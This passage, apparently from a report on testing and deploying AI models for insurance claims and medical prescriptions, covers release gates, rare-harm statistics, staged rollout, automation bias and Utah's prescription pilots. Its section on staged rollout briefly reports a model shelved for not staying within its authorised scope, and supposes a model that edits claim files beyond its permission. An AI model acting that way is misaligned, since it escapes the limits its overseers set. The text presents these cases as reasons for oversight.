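The default margin is 3 percentage points. The recommendation is to block the new version if ρ is at least 0.8, review it manually if ρ is between 0.5 and 0.8, and promote it if ρ is below 0.5.

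Suppose the old version passes 90 of 100 cases and the new one passes 88. AGO starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k passes in n cases, it estimates the pass rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 89.2% for the old version and 87.3% for the new one. The standard deviations of these estimates are 3.1 and 3.3 points. The estimated drop is therefore 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of √(3.1² + 3.3²), or 4.5. Three points is 0.23 standard deviations above the estimated drop, so a normal distribution gives a probability of about 0.41 that the drop is more than 3 points.

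Since 0.41 is below 0.5, the comparison favours promotion, although the new version has about a two-in-three chance of being worse by some amount. It would have to pass only 86 cases to trigger a review and only 82 to trigger a block. (Under the stricter rule for whole tests, the 12 failed cases would send it to a person anyway, so the comparison would serve as advice to the reviewer.)

With a threshold of 0.5, the insurer promotes a version unless a serious decline is more likely than not. For decisions about people's benefits, the insurer may prefer to promote a version only if the risk of a serious decline is below 0.1, which takes more evidence. Even if both versions passed exactly 90% of their cases, the insurer would need about 330 cases per version to get the risk that low.

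The AGO team tested its comparison on simulated results, using between 20 and 200 cases per version. The new version was 5 points worse than the old one, equal to it, or 5 points better. The team benchmarked the comparison against a simple rule that promoted the new version if its observed pass rate was no more than 3 points lower.

| Cases per version | Worse versions promoted, simple rule | Worse versions promoted, AGO | False alarms, simple rule | False alarms, AGO |
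|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% |

A false alarm here means reviewing or blocking a version that had not changed. Across the sizes tested, AGO promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the simple rule.

These results come from a stricter setting that sends a version to review when ρ reaches 0.40. With the default of 0.50, AGO promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, which at some sizes was no fewer than the simple rule promoted. The improvement therefore came more from the stricter threshold than from the probability calculation. At 200 cases, a threshold of 0.40 works much like the simple rule with a margin of about 2 points instead of 3. Even with the stricter setting, AGO promoted more than a fifth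 of the versions that were 5 points worse.

Under the strict setting, the result can also depend on chance, because AGO estimates ρ from random draws and the simulation used only 121. In the example above, where ρ is 0.41, the estimate would exceed 0.40 only slightly more than half the time. AGO records the random seed, which makes the result repeatable but doesn't reduce the role of chance. Using several thousand draws would reduce it and take almost no extra computation.

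AGO treats the two test runs as independent even when both versions decide the same cases. This is conservative, as the team claims, only when the observed drop is smaller than the margin. Suppose the new version fails six cases that the old one passed and fixes none, so it passes 84 cases instead of 90. AGO's method gives a risk of 0.73, which means manual review. A method that compares the versions case by case gives a risk above 0.8, which would block the release.

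### A gate in daily use

A simulation can't show how a gate works in a real organisation. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one that checked a marketing assistant during four weeks of internal development. Each time programmers merged a change, software put a set of test questions to the assistant. The set grew from 59 questions to 133, partly because the team added problems it found along the way. The gate had five requirements:

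| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | At least 80% |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% |
| Response time that 95% of answers met | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers that cited a source when they needed one | At least 80% |

The gate promoted a version if it met all five requirements and rolled it back if any measure fell below 70% of its requirement. It held anything in between for the engineers to examine. In 38 test runs, the gate promoted 36 versions, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the relevant answers cited a source.

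Maiorano reports that without the citation requirement, the gate would have promoted both of those versions. This shows that the requirement affected the decisions, but not that the decisions were right, because the gate itself defined what counted as a severe failure. The study did not cover customers' use of the promoted versions.

The safety requirement would be too loose for an insurer. A version could fail one safety test in 20 and still pass, and one that failed 30% of them would only go on hold. The published pseudocode also wrongly treats every measure as one where higher is better, so taken literally, it would roll back any version whose response time was under 10.5 seconds. The recorded decisions don't contain this mistake, but it is a good reason to test a gate on invented results before relying on it.

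Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts on individual answers with human opinion. Two people and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed 40 answers the gate had accepted and 20 it had rejected, without seeing its verdicts.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 83.3% | 0.359 |
| First person and gate | 66.7% | 0.167 |
| Second person and gate | 63.3% | 0.000 |
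| Judge and gate | 63.3% | 0.132 |

The published figures imply that the second person rejected four of the 40 answers the gate had accepted and two of the 20 it had rejected. That is 10% of each group, so the gate's verdict did not help predict this person's. The low agreement is partly harmless, because the gate had rejected 16 of the 20 answers for being slow, which a reader can't see. A more serious problem is that the judge rejected nine of the 40 accepted answers for faults such as invented product features and text that broke off early. The gate needed to check content as well as speed and citations.

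### How many clean cases a rare harm requires

A test of 60 or 100 cases can reveal common faults, but some harms are serious even if they happen only once in a thousand decisions. For example, the insurer might want to be sure that the model almost never pays benefits into a fraudster's account.

Suppose the model makes this mistake with probability p on each claim. The chance of seeing no mistakes in n independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

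p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three from the first section, the insurer can claim only that the rate is below 1.2% after 250 clean cases. It needs about 3,000 clean cases to claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Researchers use the rule both to plan tests and to interpret the results. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer networks, plans a few hundred runs of each configuration to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a system turned written requirements into engineering models, and all 604 cases eventually passed an automatic check. The paper claims only that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases like those tested.

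A low failure rate can still harm many people if the model is used often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. If the insurer decides 100,000 claims a year, 250 test cases without a failure are compatible with as many as 1,200 harmful decisions a year. The paper also repeats its calculation with three definitions of failure, because a broader definition gives a higher rate. The insurer should choose its definition before testing.

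The 3,000 cases have to be independent and representative. Running 600 claims five times each does not count as 3,000 independent cases. If the mistake happens only when a file contains foreign bank documents, and 1% of files do, 3,000 random claims include only about 30 that could reveal it. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) advises restarting the count whenever the mix of cases changes.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. The insurer could instead allow one failure, but it would need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

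A clean test record is less reassuring when attempts can be repeated. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. The insurer has a similar problem if fraudsters can resubmit a claim and reuse whatever worked last time.

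### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

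They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For six real programs, finding the last fault that needed fixing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have several teams write the program separately and combine the versions' outputs by vote. This works only if the versions fail independently, and in an earlier experiment with 27 versions, they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Panels of judges have the same weakness.

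Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it could meet the same standard after 1.3 years of testing. The insurer's model is closer to this case because it can decide 3,000 old claims in a few hours and its target is far less extreme.

The bottleneck is finding out whether each decision was right. If a specialist's check costs as much as a referral, $800, checking 3,000 claims would cost $2.4 million. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective on their earlier work, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly argues that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether testers can trust their method for telling right answers from wrong ones. If the insurer uses a judge that misses 40% of harmful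 decisions, 3,000 apparently clean cases provide only as much evidence as 1,800 would with a perfect judge. The insurer could then claim only that the rate of harmful decisions is below 1 in 600, rather than below 1 in 1,000.

The earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asks what a perfect record says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

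t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If we count claims instead of hours, 250 clean decisions give a 50% chance that the next 250 will all be clean and a 20% chance that the next 1,000 will be.

Prior knowledge can improve these odds. In the simplest version of the formula, it counts as b extra hours of failure-free testing, so t₀ becomes t₀ + b. But somebody who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance of a million more hours without failure needs prior knowledge worth 999,000 hours, so the test adds almost nothing to what they already believed.

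A good history with similar products doesn't provide that much confidence. If n earlier products all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe versions from the same vendor, the sixth would have an 86% chance of being safe, assuming that it resembles the others.

### What prior evidence can save

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the evidence available. For more modest targets, prior evidence can save a lot of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a cautious way to include prior evidence, using self-driving cars as an example. Assessors state only a belief they can justify, such as 80% confidence that the rate of a certain harm is at most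 1 in 10,000. Many sets of beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the insurer starts with that belief and needs to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. If the test finds no failures, the least favourable assumption is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean cases, the probability that the model meets the target is

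0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 1,730 clean cases, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. An initial confidence of 90% would reduce the number to about 830, but one of 50% would raise it to about 3,270. (The comparison is rough, because the two methods define confidence differently.)

The saving is only as sound as the initial belief, and a vendor's assurances don't justify 80% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's prior evidence could come from a separate safety system simple enough to check by conventional methods. The insurer could similarly use ordinary software to block payments to any bank account the claimant has not verified. Staff can test such a program thoroughly, and it works the same way whichever language model made the decision.

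### Testing again until the model passes

All these calculations assume that the insurer tests once. Suppose a model that isn't good enough has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor submits it five times, with new test cases each time, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Submitting five slightly different versions has much the same effect if none of them is good enough. The gate should therefore limit the number of attempts and record every failure. If the insurer allows up to five attempts, it can make each one strict enough that a bad model has only a 2% chance of passing, which keeps the chance of a bad model passing at least once just below 10%.

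Restarting the count after each failure is a less obvious version of the same mistake. If the rule asks for 250 clean claims in a row and lets staff start again whenever the model fails, every model passes eventually. A model that is wrong on 2% of claims has only a 0.6% chance of getting the first 250 right, but with restarts it will reach 250 in a row after about 7,800 claims on average.

The insurer may still want to check the results as they come in and stop early. It can do this safely with a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checking from the start. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set a suitable standard for such tests. The chance of ever approving an unsafe system must stay below a chosen level, even if the evaluator uses the results so far to decide what to test next and when to stop.

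One simple sequential test uses a running score. Suppose the insurer wants to reject models that make wrongful payments 8% of the time or more, and hopes this one does so only 4% of the time. The score starts at 1. Staff multiply it by 0.96/0.92, or about 1.04, for each correct payment and by 0.04/0.08, or 0.5, for each wrongful one. They promote the model if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true rate is 8%, the average multiplier is 0.92 × (0.96/0.92) + 0.08 × (0.04/0.08), which is 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The insurer can therefore check the score after every payment, and a model with a rate of 8% or more still has at most a 5% chance of promotion.

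A model needs 71 correct payments in a row to reach 20, and about 16 more correct payments for each wrongful one. If its true rate of wrongful payments is 4%, it will typically need about 230 payments in total. A fixed test could support the same claim with 36 payments if all were correct, but a model with a 4% error rate would fail that test about three times in four.

The sequential test requires a correct label for each payment, and it applies to one version of the model. If the vendor changes the model during the test, the score goes back to 1, and the restart counts as another attempt.

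## Stages of real use, from shadow running to acting alone

A model that passes the disability insurer's gate doesn't have to get full authority at once. Organisations usually increase a model's authority in stages:

| Stage | What happens to a claim | Who bears the cost of the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Staff decide it as before. The insurer records the model's decision but doesn't act on it | Nobody, because the decision has no effect |
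| Advice | A specialist sees the model's recommendation, then decides | The insurer or the claimant, if the advice misleads the specialist |
| Action after approval | The model prepares a payment and a specialist approves or rejects it | The same, and the specialist may have to answer for the approval |
| Acting alone on a small share | The model decides some claims with no check beforehand | The insurer and claimants, on a limited number of claims |
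| Wider use | The model decides most claims. Staff check a random sample afterwards | The insurer and claimants, on every claim outside the sample |

Some models should not reach even a shadow run. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Similarly, the insurer's gate should block a model that has permission to pay claims but also edits the claim files.

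### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the model decides live claims as they arrive, with real gaps in the files and faults in the databases. Staff decide the same claims without seeing the model's decisions. The insurer learns how often the model refers claims, how long it takes, and how its decisions compare with the staff's.

Auditors need to check some of the claims on which the model and staff agree, because both can be wrong. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 2,000 claims, and auditors find that the model was wrong on 120 of those. The auditors also check a random 100 of the other 1,800 claims and find two errors, which suggests about 36 errors among the 1,800. The model's estimated error rate is then 156 in 2,000, or 7.8%, compared with 6% if the insurer counts only the disagreements. Two errors in 100 are compatible with about 4 to 127 errors in the 1,800, so any further audits should go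 to claims on which the model and staff agreed.

A shadow run affects nobody, so it can't show how people would react to the model. Dishonest claimants can't learn what gets past it, and specialists have no chance to rely on it too much. If the model would have asked a claimant for another document, the request is never sent, so there is no reply. When staff refuse a claim that the model would have paid, the claim's outcome may stay unknown, as in a replay test.

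The insurer should send the model back to testing if it pays a claim on an expired policy, or if its referral rate differs from the replay result by more than a preset limit.

### Advice to a human

Once specialists see the model's recommendations, the insurer can find out whether the model improves their decisions. This requires a comparison group that works without it.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on such a comparison. Its tool, AI Consult, checked clinicians' notes during a visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for the most serious concerns. The clinician still made every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated 5,666 of them and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment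 errors among clinicians who had the tool.

The effect on patients was less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. The physicians rated written records, so the tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

Training made a large difference. At first, roughly 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red signal still unresolved. After Penda coached its clinicians and encouraged them to use the tool, the share fell to about 20% in the group that could see the signals. A shadow run could not have predicted this improvement, which came from the clinicians' response.

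The insurer should withdraw the advice if specialists who see it make worse decisions than those who don't. This can happen even when the model is more accurate than the specialists, if they follow its bad recommendations and ignore its good ones.

### When reviewers defer to the model

In the next stage, a payment goes out as soon as a specialist approves it. A high approval rate does not by itself show that the model is accurate, because a specialist who approved everything without reading it would produce a rate of 100%.

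Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of deference in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
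| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group was right on fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. In this test 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so specialists who see an error only once in 50 claims may be even less alert.

Deference makes the model look better. If the model is wrong on a share e of claims, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors and approve everything else, the approval rate is

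1 − e × c.

If a model is wrong on 10% of claims, careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors approve 92% of its decisions, while careless reviewers who catch 20% approve 98%.

The insurer can estimate c with planted errors. Suppose staff put 50 wrong decisions into the specialists' queue over several months, and the specialists catch 30, which puts c at about 60%. If they also reject 6% of the model's real decisions, all correctly, the model's true error rate is about 6% / 0.6, or 10%. With only 50 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 8% to 13%. The estimated error rate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Staff also have to stop the planted payments before any money leaves.

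As another check, specialists can record their own decisions on a random share of claims before seeing the model's. If they agree with the model on 85% of these claims but approve 96% of its decisions on the other claims, where they see its decision first, the 11-point gap measures the model's influence. Some of that influence may be good, because the model's output may include something the specialist missed, so auditors should examine claims from both groups.

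Deciding first also changes how people use advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists work with an AI, either giving a provisional answer before seeing its advice or seeing the advice from the start. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Working this way permanently would protect the insurer from some bad advice but waste some good advice, a drawback that doesn't arise when the purpose is only to measure the model.

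### Approval in practice: Utah's prescription pilot

A pilot in Utah shows how hard approval figures are to interpret. A chatbot from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription. The system checks a national record of dispensed medicines for a newer prescription, and the chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

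Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico report, said that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The contract requires much less. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, counts patients across all medicines:

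| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

If 250 patients were spread evenly across the medicines, each medicine would have fewer than two. In practice, a few medicines account for many prescriptions, so doctors might not review any renewals of a rarely used one.

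The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. Without a fixed standard, the phases are a schedule for reducing review, and officials decide what counts as safe after they see the results.

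Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study tested a different use from renewing long-term medicines, and it measured agreement with clinicians rather than patient outcomes.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results and notes that the sample was small. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. If doctors would have renewed all the prescriptions in the overly cautious referrals, they agreed with the AI on about 85% of all cases, with a kappa of about 0.61.

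When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. Because second doctors reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, their reviews could only raise this figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have supported renewal in about 86% of cases.

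The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. But the reviewers were physicians working for Doctronic, the AI's developer. The contract doesn't require them to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and it doesn't require the company to test them with planted errors, so some of their agreement may be deference to the AI. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

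The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a dispensing record may leave out, such as new kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the medicine. If the patient doesn't mention such a change, the AI and the doctor can both miss it, and the pilot will count the case as agreement.

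The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their health records rather than requiring it. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions with limited information, and that a strict rule would shut out patients without a regular doctor. It conceded that the comparison is imperfect because the pilot covers long-term illness, where records matter most. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal.

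In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment and complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it started. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of phase one, but not of the later phases, when patients may receive the medicine before any doctor has looked at the case.

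Responsibility for harm was also unclear. The state agreed not to enforce certain professional rules against Doctronic. The contract still preserves patients' right to sue, but the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford researcher Michelle Mello considers the contract unclear about who is accountable if an error injures a patient.

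After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reported incidents is only mildly reassuring, because a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect the decline with a prescription renewal. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to fully automate them soon.

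Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given that doctors found many referrals overly cautious. Tuning would create a new version of the system, and the doctors' phase-one reviews would be evidence about the previous version.

### Acting alone on a small share

When the model acts alone, the insurer gets evidence that no earlier stage can provide. It learns whether fraudsters adapt to the model, and what happens to claims that staff would have refused but the model pays.

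The choice of claims determines what the insurer can conclude. A random 5% of all claims represents the rest, but includes some dangerous ones. Starting with low-risk claims is safer but gives little evidence about harder ones. Utah took the low-risk route with a second company, Nolla Health. Its AI has been writing new prescriptions since October 2026, but only for eight acne treatments applied to the skin, so even a perfect result would not show that it could safely prescribe heart medicines. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the review is weekly, after the AI has sent the prescription (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

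Nolla's pilot also addresses some of the criticism of Doctronic's. The company met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies in Utah's programme need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

Letting the model decide even a small share of cases alone is risky when outcomes are slow to arrive. Suppose the insurer lets the model pay 5,000 claims alone in a year and expects 4% of the payments to be wrongful. If the true rate is 12%, the model will make 400 more wrongful payments than expected, at a cost of $4 million, before most of the outcomes are known. The insurer therefore needs specialists to check some payments straight away. Suppose they check a random 300, at a cost of $240,000, and find 36 wrongful. The interval for the true rate runs from 8.3% to 15.7%, which is entirely above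 the 8% break-even point, so the insurer should stop the model.

The number of reviews in Utah's second phase therefore matters. The contract requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. By the rule of three, 1,000 reviews that found no harmful decisions would support a claim that the rate of such decisions is below 0.3%, while 100 would only support a claim that it is below 3%.

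Software engineers call a small live trial a canary, and they often program it to end automatically if results get worse. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a canary system sold by their company, FlowX.AI. A new version first has to beat the old one on past cases, then handles perhaps 10% of live traffic. If its scores fall, the software switches back to the old version. The system reacts quickly to faults that software or a judge can detect, but not to wrongful payments that nobody discovers for a year.

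Their example of an invented insurer also shows why an improvement isn't enough. The insurer's target for correctness is 0.90. The new version raises the score from 0.72 to 0.88 on 50 test cases, which is still below the target, but it moves on to the live trial because the rule requires only a significant improvement at an acceptable cost. The disability insurer's gate should require both an improvement and a minimum standard.

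Regulators can also supervise live trials without waiving a licensing law. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs AI Live Testing, which helps financial firms test AI systems they are ready to use in the market. Its first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Firms that take part get advice and technical support from the regulator, but taking part isn't evidence that a firm's model makes good decisions.

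### Wider use with an audit sample

Once the model is in wider use, the insurer fully checks a random sample of its decisions, regardless of the model's or judge's assessment. This audit shows whether the error rate changes as claims change, and it can reveal outcomes that the insurer would otherwise not see because of the model's decisions.

An audit sample is poor at catching rare harms. Suppose a fault causes five harmful renewals a month in Utah's third phase. If doctors review 10% of renewals, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one harmful renewal in the first month, and a 79% chance within three months. If they review 5%, the chances are 23% and 54%. These figures assume that doctors recognise every harmful renewal they review. The audit therefore needs to be supplemented with complaints, pharmacists' queries and automatic checks on the most dangerous errors.

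The insurer should decide in advance which results would reduce the model's authority and by how much. For example, if the audited error rate rises above 8%, specialists could go back to approving every payment. A new version of the model could go back to a shadow run. If a new type of illness appears in the claims, specialists can take over those claims while the model continues with the rest.

Going back a stage works only if enough people can still do the job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of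 the fall. The insurer can reduce the risk of lost skills by having specialists decide some ordinary claims without the model. It could also check the model against these blind first decisions.

### What the law requires before use

The European Union's AI Act will require much of this testing for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Developers will have to test these systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also design each system to help its overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In life and health insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't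 mention claims, so the disability insurer's model may fall outside it.

US banking regulators' guidance on model risk doesn't cover generative models, but a bank that uses one to make loan decisions still has to obey lending law.

US medical-device law requires some software to get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) notes that many AI tools fall outside FDA oversight and that clearance doesn't necessarily require evidence of better patient outcomes. It also cites a study of roughly 1,000 AI-enabled devices, which found that most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested and that many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

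The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state has also waived its own licensing requirement, so patients' protection depends mainly on the contract and the state office that enforces it.

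## Whether better test scores predict better outcomes

Once the disability insurer's model is deciding real claims, staff will rewrite its prompt and the vendor will offer new versions. Suppose a new prompt raises the judge's pass rate from 82% to 86%. The insurer could release it at once, or first run a live trial that randomly assigns claims to the old and new prompts and compares the outcomes. The trial would take more than a year, so the insurer needs to know whether a higher score usually means better outcomes.

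### Gains in scores and gains in outcomes

A judge can agree closely with experts and still be a poor guide to which change to release. Suppose the judge and the experts grade both the decision and the explanation, and agree on nearly every claim. One change makes the explanations clearer, which raises the pass rate by six points, but the model still pays the same claims. Another change makes the model check for signs of work during the waiting period, which raises the pass rate by only one point but prevents a third of the wrongful payments. An insurer that released only the change with the larger gain in pass rate would choose the wrong one, even if the judge graded every output correctly.

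Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, separates four claims that people make about a test:

| Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| The judge grades individual outputs as experts do | Expert labels |
| The test ranks different models as people do | Comparison with people's preferences |
| Within one trial, the score accounts for the whole effect on the outcome | The score and the outcome for the same person |
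| Across many changes, gains in the score predict gains in the outcome | Results of past live trials |

Evaluators usually check the first two claims, but the decision to release a change depends on the fourth. Schultzberg proves that the third claim can be true when the fourth is false. In his example, every change raises the score, but a higher score goes with better outcomes for half of the changes and worse outcomes for the other half. A rise in the score then doesn't help predict whether the next change will help.

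Clinical researchers face the same problem with surrogate measures, which they can observe sooner than the outcomes that matter to patients. In the late 1980s, doctors expected that using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. A randomised trial of more than 1,700 patients found that the drugs increased deaths.

A surrogate must therefore be linked to the final result in individual patients, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must also be tightly correlated with its effect on that result, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024). *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) ranks trial evidence of this correlation as the most important kind for deciding which treatments to fund. Common surrogates often lack this evidence.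 In cancer trials, for example, a treatment's effect on how long patients live without their disease getting worse usually correlates only weakly or moderately with its effect on survival, according to *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* (2023).

People may also use a better language model differently, which complicates testing. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that help people write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new model's first answers are so good that most of its users move on to difficult requests. In the second round it succeeds 72% of the time and the old model 83%, so a live trial could favour the worse model. Li shows that a live trial and a test on identical requests will rank the models the same way if the new model's advantage on identical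 requests is large enough compared with the shift in what people ask. The insurer can limit this problem by assigning claims at random, so that specialists can't pass harder claims to the version they trust more.

The best evidence that test gains can predict live results comes from the digital bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares about ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The two versions with the largest reductions in judged failures, about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gain in customer satisfaction, 37 points. A version that barely improved on the test had almost no gain in satisfaction.

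This is encouraging, but each version built on earlier ones, so the ten were not independent changes. The first couldn't look up a delivery, and adding that ability would have improved both measures. The team also used the judge's scores to discard unpromising versions before any customer saw them. Satisfaction would be a poor outcome for the insurer to use, because claimants who are wrongly paid are usually satisfied too.

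### A rule for releasing, rejecting or testing a change

Schultzberg uses a record of past changes to set a rule for which new changes need a live trial. For each new change, the evaluator uses the gain in the test score to estimate the probability that the change will improve the outcome. The team releases the change without a live trial if that probability is at least 90%, rejects it if the probability is at most 10%, and runs a live trial otherwise.

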